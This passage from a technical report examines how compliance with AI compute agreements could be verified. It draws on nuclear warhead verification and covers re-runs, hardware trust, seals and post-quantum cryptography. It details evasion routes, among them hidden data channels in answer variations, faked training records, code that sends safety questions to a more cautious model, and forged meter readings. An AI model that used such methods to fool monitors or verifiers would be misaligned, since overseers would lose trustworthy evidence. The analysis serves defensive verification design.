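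A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into detectors, where some of the neutrons leave visible bubbles. Before the inspection, the owner secretly loads the detectors with a negative image of the reference warhead. Suppose the beam would produce 1,000 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, and 300 behind a genuine warhead. The owner preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings the total to 1,000, as it does in every other detector, so the inspector sees a flat image with random noise, as if no warhead were there. If the owner has altered the warhead so that 400 bubbles form, the total is 1,100.

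The owner could also cheat by preparing a negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner must supply two preloaded sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the other. The negative made for the fake has a 50 per cent chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it produces a visible mismatch. A cheat's chance of escaping detection in all five rounds is one in 32, and Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

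Later experiments supported the principle using harmless objects:

- Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, arranged aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. The matching arrangement gave a flat image, and three altered arrangements clearly did not. A fourth, with aluminium in place of one steel cube, was less certain. Chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3 per cent of the time.
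- Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which are better at distinguishing isotopes. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for two isotopes of plutonium. Measurements of about five minutes exposed objects with the wrong mixture. A fake of the wrong shape passed when viewed from the front but failed when turned by 45 degrees.

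Neither team used nuclear material, and Engel and Danagoulian's method would require removing the plutonium core from the warhead. In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* still described the best protocol as not fully worked out.

### How software differs from a warhead

Even a perfect examination of a model file in a trusted cluster does not show what the operator's chips are running, because the model can have any number of copies elsewhere. By contrast, a warhead in an inspection room cannot also be on a missile, so once inspectors have confirmed that it is genuine and watched its dismantlement, there is one fewer in the world. Only the traffic record links the examined model to the operator's chips, and it covers only the machines that have taps.

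Stealing model weights is also more serious than stealing an image of a warhead. The image might help a rival design a warhead, but a rival with enough chips could use the weights the same day.

Copying also lets the cluster run thousands of tests on a model without touching the original. The verifier can check that the cluster works by giving it genuine and falsified records from a publicly available model and seeing whether it can tell them apart. The plutonium inspectors had no equally realistic material for testing their equipment.

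A trusted cluster is much closer to an information barrier than to the bubble detectors, because its computers read all the secrets and only the output is limited. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's 2014 paper suggests applying their approach to computations on confidential data, but the experiments compared only solid objects. The random choice does carry over to software, because an operator who has to finalize its records before the verifier selects a sample cannot prepare only the parts that will be checked.

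### Re-runs that do not match

An honest re-run can give a different answer because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, and the tiny rounding differences that result can occasionally change a word in the answer.

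Cankaya argues that an exact match is possible if the operator records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests ran together. Only the last of these changes during normal inference. The operator would also have to record the numbers that determine the model's random choices of words. Cankaya has reproduced one chip's rounding on different hardware, but only with slow software and a model of 4 billion weights. Imitating a complete AI chip would be much slower still. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that it would take roughly 10,000 times the normal computation.

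A verifier who accepts small mismatches gives the operator a way to smuggle out data. The operator could send a hidden 0 or 1 by choosing between two acceptable words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second from 200,000 busy GPUs. The table compares that with two other routes. The middle row assumes that shielding and jamming limit hidden radio and power-line signals to one kilobit per second, which Cankaya considers much more achievable than blocking them completely.

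| Hidden route | Capacity | Time to send a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences in answers | 40 megabits per second | Under 3 days |
| Radio or power-line signals | 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | About 22 million years |

Exact re-runs would close the first route, so they would help contain secret work as well as settle disputes. A mismatch might be caused by a false record, a software error or a faulty chip. Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which errors occur in honest operation, and agreeing beforehand how to investigate other mismatches.

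### Records prepared in advance

A successful re-run shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but not that the operator ran that program. Baker and colleagues describe a fake training program that reads finished weights hidden in its data and copies them into the model. The re-run would match perfectly, even though the real training happened elsewhere, perhaps on forbidden data.

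An operator could also join the records of two different runs. If the false join lies in one of 1,000 intervals, a verifier who re-runs 30 of them has a 3 per cent chance of testing it. Checking every interval for sudden jumps in the weights takes little compute and would be more effective.

Randomness makes other forgeries harder. The verifier can require training to start from random weights and use the data in random order, which prevents the operator from arranging the data to produce a chosen result. Models also tend to fit recent training data best, so the verifier can check each checkpoint for signs of the text supposedly used just before it. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but note that experimental testing has been limited. A random order fixed in advance also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data during training.

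During inference, the declared code might detect questions about safety and send them to a more cautious model. Re-running that code would reproduce the deception, so somebody also has to inspect the code for hidden rules that treat some questions differently.

### Hardware that neither side trusts

The operator may fear that the verifier's computers will steal its model, and the verifier may fear that the operator's computers will always report "pass". A processor that both trust would solve this problem, but Cankaya advises against trying to build one. Nuclear researchers have tried to do something similar for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

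Cankaya proposes three small clusters instead, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Splitters send the same inputs to all three, and a result leaves the room only if the three outputs agree. The operator receives a copy of everything released, so it can check that the message contains only the result. The installation might fit in three racks. The clusters need different suppliers and software, because a flaw common to all three could defeat the comparison.

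Repeating a large model's computation quickly may still require AI chips that the verifier distrusts. In Cankaya's design, a simple trusted computer gives such a chip the question but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip cannot just copy that answer. The trusted computer then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

Random inspection can help with simpler equipment. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors and the host takes apart a random selection to look for hidden functions. An operator could inspect a verifier's taps the same way.

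The verifier may also want to know whether the operator's own machines hold an undeclared model. Cankaya describes filling a machine's memory with random data and then demanding randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. If the operator has kept something else in the memory, it has to fetch the missing data from elsewhere. Local memory responds in about a tenth of a microsecond, while another server takes one or two microseconds. The test would interrupt a pod's work for tens of minutes. Cankaya also knows of no demonstration that the test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

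### Licensing and disabling distant chips

All these checks need people on site. A remote licence, which a chip must keep receiving to run at full speed, is meant to work without them, so the chip has to distinguish the verifier's licence from an imitation. An operator who controls the cable can send any signal the verifier can, except one that requires the secret key. Once that key is public, the operator can license its own chips indefinitely. A remote shutdown command carries a further risk, because anyone who can forge it could disable another country's data centres.

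No physical substitute is known for either function. If public-key methods were the only ones to fail, shared secrets installed at the factory could replace signatures, as in a fixed set, but an operator might still extract them. An inspector in the building could switch off the power by hand, but the order would have to arrive by a route the inspector trusts, such as a courier.

A manufacturer could also build chips that stop permanently after a fixed number of hours. They would need no message to shut down and would stop even in a hidden data centre, but honest operators' chips would stop too. If fitting a new physical part could extend a chip's life, renewing 100,000 chips every 90 days at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours, or about 35 full-time technicians. The parts would have to be very hard to copy, and inspectors would have to make sure none reached an undeclared site.

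## Cryptography hidden inside physical methods

Many physical methods depend on secret keys, though less visibly than remote licences do. They need keys because their measurements have to travel from the operator's building to the verifier. When a power meter reports over the internet, only a cryptographic signature shows that the reading came from that meter. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, point out that most of the inspectors' equipment contains digital systems that process and transmit data, and that the IAEA's conclusions rely on the integrity of those data.

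### One power reading from sensor to verdict

Suppose a verifier's meter on a rack of 72 chips measures 94 kilowatts at 14:00 on 3 March. The operator is secretly training a model on the rack and wants the verifier to believe the rack drew only 30 kilowatts.

The sensor in a power meter needs no cryptography itself. A small processor in the meter multiplies the sensor's voltage by a calibration factor to get kilowatts. If the operator installs software that uses a factor about a third as large, the meter reports about a third of the true power. The operator could also swap the meter for a replica, alter the reading in transit, or send a reading from a night of low power use with a false timestamp. Or it could leave the reading unchanged and wait to see it before submitting a declaration that matches.

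| What the verifier needs to know | Usual evidence | Evidence without keys |
|---|---|---|
| The meter is genuine | An answer that requires the meter's secret key | Random marks that match the verifier's photographs |
| Its software is unchanged | The manufacturer's signature | Read-only memory that an inspector compares with a reference copy |
| Nobody altered the reading | A signature on each message | A display read in person, storage carried by hand, or a guarded cable |
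| The time is correct | A signed time stamp | A sealed clock that an inspector checks against a watch |
| The operator fixed its declaration beforehand | A signed declaration | A sealed copy, deposited before the operator can see the readings |

A gap in any row can make the result unreliable. For example, if a meter has the wrong calibration factor, its reading will be wrong even though the signature on it is valid.

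The clock is the easiest part to replace. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 52 seconds in 30 days, which hardly matters when the verifier is counting chip-hours. An inspector can test the clock and the recording together by connecting a 5-kilowatt heater to the metered circuit and switching it on and off at random moments. If the resulting steps in power are missing from the stored record or appear at the wrong times, it is not a true record of that circuit.

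The final comparison between reading and declaration needs no keys if the verifier does it on its own computer, out of the operator's reach.

### Telemetry from the chip

Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector relies on the chip's own readings, list three protections that the hardware would need against an operator who owns the chips:

- A protected path from the chip's counters to the monitoring program. Without it, the operator's software could simply return invented values.
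- A signature on the readings, made with a key rooted in the hardware. Each message also has to be tied to a fresh random number to prevent replays.
- Secure boot for the monitoring program. Otherwise the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference.

The second and third protections normally use public-key cryptography, and the first may too. Today's chips are a poor starting point. Ansari compares three designs for metering computation on a chip and rates reusing existing performance counters as the weakest against a hostile operator, because the counters were built for debugging and are accessible to firmware.

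The same detector needs much less protection when a cloud company uses it to detect customers hiding training on rented chips, a case Rahman and Tajdari also consider. The customer controls only its own programs, while the company reads the counters through system software that it runs itself. The company can therefore trust the readings without a signature, but a foreign government inspecting the company needs one.

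### Seals and cameras that send reports

The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) detects opening by physical means but protects its report with cryptography. It sends a pulse of laser light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. If somebody opens the loop, the seal records the date, the time and how long the loop stayed open. According to the IAEA's 2011 manual, there was no known way to splice the fibre, which is 9 micrometres across, between two pulses. The seal authenticates and encrypts its report with stored keys, and even an inspector standing beside it with a reader relies on those keys.

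The manual does not name the seal's algorithms, but it states that the surveillance cameras use public-key cryptography and that the links to Vienna use IPsec, a standard for protecting internet traffic. Computers usually agree on IPsec keys through a protocol called IKE, which the University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* lists among the protocols that need changes to resist quantum computers.

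Sandia National Laboratories has described its own seals in more detail. Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, set out four generations of a seal that reports by radio or network. (A "signature" in the first generation is a code that anyone with the shared secret could produce.)

| Generation | Signatures | Encryption | If public-key methods fail |
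|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Both still work |
| 2 | Public-key | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Signatures fail |
| 3 | Public-key, with a central authority vouching for each seal | Shared secret, loaded by hand | Signatures fail |
| 4 | As in generation 3 | Shared secret, agreed over the network by public-key methods | Both fail |

Each generation of seals fixes a problem in the previous one. In the first generation, staff had to load and track two keys for every seal, and a thief could copy the keys in transit. Second-generation seals create their own private keys but send the matching public keys over the operator's network. The operator could replace a public key with its own and then sign altered messages that the verifier would accept. In the third generation, the inspectorate prevents this by signing each seal's public key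 in a secure place before installation. The fourth generation removes the remaining work of loading encryption keys by hand.

The newer seals are easier to manage and harder to steal secrets from, but they depend more on public-key mathematics. If that mathematics were broken, encryption would still offer some protection in the second and third generations, because an operator without the shared secret could not alter a message without turning it into obvious nonsense. The fourth generation would lose that protection too. It discards temporary keys after use so that someone who later steals the seal's permanent key cannot read old messages, but after such a break, an operator who had recorded the exchange could calculate the temporary private keys from the public ones.

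*Quantum Computers and Preparing Future-Proof Encryption* (Doiron, 2018) introduced this risk at the IAEA's safeguards symposium. *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards* (Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues, 2021) reviewed all of the IAEA's published data-security requirements, assessed the threat from quantum computers and recommended near-term changes. The agency's policy is to follow bodies such as NIST when it chooses algorithms, so NIST's post-quantum standards should reach its new equipment, but seals and cameras already in the field are harder to change.

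### Enclosures that erase keys

Switches and a foil of fine wires protect the electronics of an EOSS seal. If somebody opens or drills into the housing, the seal deletes its keys and becomes unusable. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps this defence running when the main power fails. Sandia's seal also destroys its keys, then switches to a default key that the inspectorate recognises as a sign of tampering.

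Erasing a key stops an operator from stealing it but not from calculating it. An operator that can work out the seal's private key from its public key can open the housing, let the seal erase everything, and keep sending correctly signed "closed" messages from a laptop. It can also block the seal's alarm, because it controls the network. Erasure still works if the seal uses a shared secret, because the operator has no public key to calculate from.

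Only the remote alarm depends on the keys, so the enclosure still works as an ordinary tamper-evident seal. A visiting inspector can see the damaged housing and cut foil, and can find that the seal no longer responds.

The flexHEG enclosures have a less obvious weakness in how their rules are updated. In the design by Petrie and Aarne, the processor inside accepts new rules if enough of the parties named in advance approve them, normally with digital signatures. An operator who could forge those signatures could remove every limit on training without touching the enclosure, so an antifuse or a charge of nanothermite would never trigger. To avoid signatures, the parties could fix the rules at the factory, which would lose the flexibility the design is named for, or send inspectors to load each update through a sealed port.

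### Signed software in meters and switches

Even ordinary equipment now checks signatures when it starts. Axis Communications, which makes network cameras, describes a startup chain in which a program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, and so on until the camera is working. Petrie and Aarne write that a device should also refuse software versions older than the one it has. Otherwise an operator could reinstall an early release that has a valid signature but a known flaw.

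An operator who can forge the manufacturer's signature can make a meter or a network switch accept the operator's own software. A software update may not fix this, because the first signature check is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite.

Read-only software removes the need for a signature. The manufacturer writes the whole program into memory that cannot be changed, and inspectors compare samples with a reference copy. They need to remove the memory and read it with their own equipment, because a rigged meter could display the expected program while running another. They also need a seal on the housing to show that nobody has swapped the memory since the inspection.

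This works best for simple devices. Coram and colleagues note that simpler electronics are easier to examine for hidden features, including by taking samples apart. A meter that multiplies, adds a timestamp and stores the result could be very simple, unlike a camera that compresses images and detects movement.

### Records fixed by hashes

Hashing uses no key, but a hash of the operator's records is useful only if the verifier receives the correct hash in time. In Cankaya's design, taps in the data centre hash the network traffic and send the hashes out through an optical fibre. A splitter sends the same signal to both sides, and each stores the hashes. Each side also records the arrival times itself, because a time stamp from the tap could carry hidden data in its last digits.

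Cankaya leaves open how to protect the rest of the route to the verifier. One suggestion is to put a device that represents the verifier in or near the building. Another is to have the taps sign running summaries of all the hashes so far, so that the verifier would notice if the operator had dropped one. Those signatures would add cryptographic keys to a method that had avoided them. The hashes could instead be kept without such keys in an on-site store that neither side can open alone.

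The trusted cluster that re-runs the operator's work also depends on cryptography. Cankaya suggests that a simple computer could check that both sides have signed a program before the cluster runs it. If the operator could forge the verifier's signature, it could load a program that returns "pass" for everything. Without signatures, each side could bring its own copy of the program on a disc, and they could compare the two bit by bit in the guarded room.

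Small records don't need hashes, because each side can keep a complete copy. A building meter, for example, produces only half a gigabyte a year. Hashes are useful for network traffic, where a second full copy would double the cost of storage.

### What is lost when the keys fail

These dependencies differ in how much damage a failure does.

| Effect of failure | Where it applies | What the verifier can do |
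|---|---|---|
| The evidence is worthless and has no direct physical substitute | A chip's own telemetry and attestations | Use a different measurement, such as an outside probe |
| The evidence is worthless until somebody replaces the broken step | Signing meters, electronic seals, cameras, software checks, hashes sent over a network | Visit, carry storage, guard a cable, keep sealed copies or use read-only software |
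| The evidence survives, but secrecy or convenience suffers | Encryption of readings, remote battery checks, declarations by email | Send a courier, or accept that others can read the data |

Loss of secrecy can be harmful. The IAEA manual warns that an operator who can see an instrument's readings may learn its errors and adjust declarations to match. For example, suppose 10,000 chips together do 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations a month. An operator who knows that the meter reads 3 per cent low could hide nearly 4 × 10²³ of those operations without creating a mismatch. The manual also recommends hiding reports about the equipment's condition until any faults are fixed. An attacker who learns that a backup battery has failed, for instance, knows when to cut the main power.

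Signed declarations are also meant to stop a state from later denying what it declared. States once sent their declarations to the IAEA by post or by hand, and a signed paper copy in each side's safe would still work, though it would take days to arrive instead of seconds.

### What the physical replacements cost

| Replacement | Delay | Staff | Access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a display in person | Until the next visit | One inspector per visit | The meter room |
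| Carrying storage by hand | Until the next collection, plus the journey | One inspector or courier per collection | The recorder |
| Dedicated guarded cable | Almost none | About five people for each post guarded day and night | The cable's whole route |
| Duplicate sealed records | None for recording; both sides must attend to open them | Two keyholders and periodic seal checks | A shared store |
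| Read-only software | None for readings; every correction needs a visit | Technicians and inspectors together | Every device |

A display gives the least information for the effort. If it shows only the present power, an inspector learns the power draw only at the time of the visit. A counter of total kilowatt-hours is much better, because the difference between readings from two visits gives all the energy used in between. That is enough for compute accounting, but it would not show how power use rises and falls during a training run.

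Storing the readings keeps that detail, and the IAEA has long used this method. One of its camera systems can transmit its pictures or save them on a removable disk that staff carry to a review station. Another saves up to 150,000 images on a 2-gigabyte card, enough for 208 days at one picture every two minutes. The frequency of visits therefore rarely depends on storage space, and the verifier has to choose how long a delay it can accept. With weekly collection, an inspector would have the first readings from a 29-day training run about three weeks before it ended.

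Visits are the main expense. If each visit takes one inspector one day, collecting readings daily from 100 data centres would take 36,500 inspector-days a year. According to the American Nuclear Society, IAEA inspectors spent 13,612 days in the field worldwide, and 137 facilities were under remote monitoring. Weekly collection would take 5,200 inspector-days a year, a little over a third of the IAEA's total. Large sites may need resident inspectors anyway to witness repairs, and those inspectors could collect the readings at little extra cost.

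A guarded cable avoids the delay but works only over short distances. It could connect the meters to an inspectors' office in the same building, and one-way optical links would prevent the office from sending anything back into the data hall. Guarding a cable across a border is unrealistic, so the inspectors would still need another way to tell their government what they found. A courier or a secret shared in advance could protect that short message.

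Read-only software is inexpensive, but correcting a mistake in it means replacing the memory in every meter. If each replacement takes ten minutes, correcting 139 rack meters at one site takes about 23 hours. A hundred such sites would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one technician, and inspectors would have to renew every seal the technician broke.

### If only public-key methods fail

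Most of these burdens are unnecessary if hashes and shared secrets still work. Cryptographers measure a method's strength in bits, where 128 bits means an attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Against ordinary computers, the University of Waterloo lists RSA with 2,048-bit keys at 112 bits and elliptic curves with 256-bit keys at 128 bits. It lists both of these common public-key methods at zero against a quantum computer. AES, a shared-secret cipher, loses only half its strength, falling from 128 bits to 64 with a 128-bit key and from 256 to 128 with a 256-bit key.

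A quantum attack that needs 2⁶⁴ steps would take 585 years at a billion steps per second, although an attacker with many machines could shorten that. An attack that needs 2¹²⁸ steps is out of reach. A verifier can therefore protect shared-secret methods against quantum computers by using longer keys, but this might not work against a new mathematical attack on the cipher itself.

Inspectors could load a shared secret into each meter when they install and seal it. If each meter had separate keys for authentication and encryption, as Sandia's first seal did, 100 sites with 139 meters each would need 27,800 keys. The keys would fit in less than a megabyte, but the verifier would have to keep each one secret and match it to the right meter. Sealed duplicate records could settle disputes over who wrote a report, which shared secrets alone cannot do.

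Signed software could also remain usable. A manufacturer releases perhaps only a few versions a year, so it could sign each one with a one-use signature based on hashes, a method that is awkward for a meter that reports every second.

Chips with fixed public-key circuits have no such remedy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a new hardware security feature and replacing the chips without it in leading AI work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. A new signature circuit would probably take about as long.

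Old records are also at risk. *Quantum Attacks Targeting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) warns that broken signatures could make evidence inadmissible in investigations after an incident at a plant. Signed meter readings have the same weakness. If somebody breaks the signature algorithm in 2030, a reading signed in 2026 will look no different from one forged in 2030. A copy that the verifier locked away in 2026 would still be good evidence for the verifier.

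### New algorithms or a physical fallback

For everyday use, replacing the algorithms takes much less work than removing cryptography. Thousands of meters can receive a software update in a day, whereas physical collection takes thousands of inspector-days every year. Remote reports also arrive quickly enough to stop a training run.

The replacement is still a large job because organisations have to rework key management, communication protocols and applications as well as the algorithms, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here’s why it’s important to build long-term cryptographic resilience* (2024). *Launch / Award Event #169 Report Launch*, Digital Watch's record of a conference session, reports that American and European agencies had set 2035 as the target for finishing. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 suggest that verifiers may have less time.

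A verifier can update its meters cheaply only before the old signature algorithm is broken, because equipment normally checks an update's signature to confirm that it is genuine. After the break, a meter cannot distinguish the verifier's repair from an operator's forgery. Somebody then has to visit every meter, just when the verifier has the least trust in its remote evidence.

The need for a fallback also depends on how long the equipment will stay in place. The IAEA's ultrasonic seals can last for decades, far longer than anyone can safely predict that an algorithm will stay secure. AI chips are replaced sooner. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a chip generation stops being useful for leading AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears, so meters built into racks might be removed with the chips. Meters for whole buildings, cable taps and camera housings could stay much longer.

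Using several checks at once also gives less protection if they share an algorithm. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which use technology: security features in chips, network taps and analogue sensors. If all three report through the same signature scheme, a mathematical discovery that broke the scheme could disable them together. The other three layers (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) would remain.

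A fallback can run alongside the remote system. Each meter could transmit signed readings every day and also keep a plain copy inside its sealed housing. A 32-gigabyte card can hold about 60 years of readings from a building meter, which is longer than the card would last. Inspectors could collect the copies every three months and compare them with what the verifier received. This would expose a forged transmission even if nobody yet knew that the signature algorithm was broken. Covering 100 sites would take 400 visits a year.

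Collection every three months would be too slow as the only check, so the parties would have to agree in advance to switch to weekly collection once they stop trusting the signatures, and train enough inspectors for it. An operator who had just learned to forge readings would have little reason to grant the extra access later.
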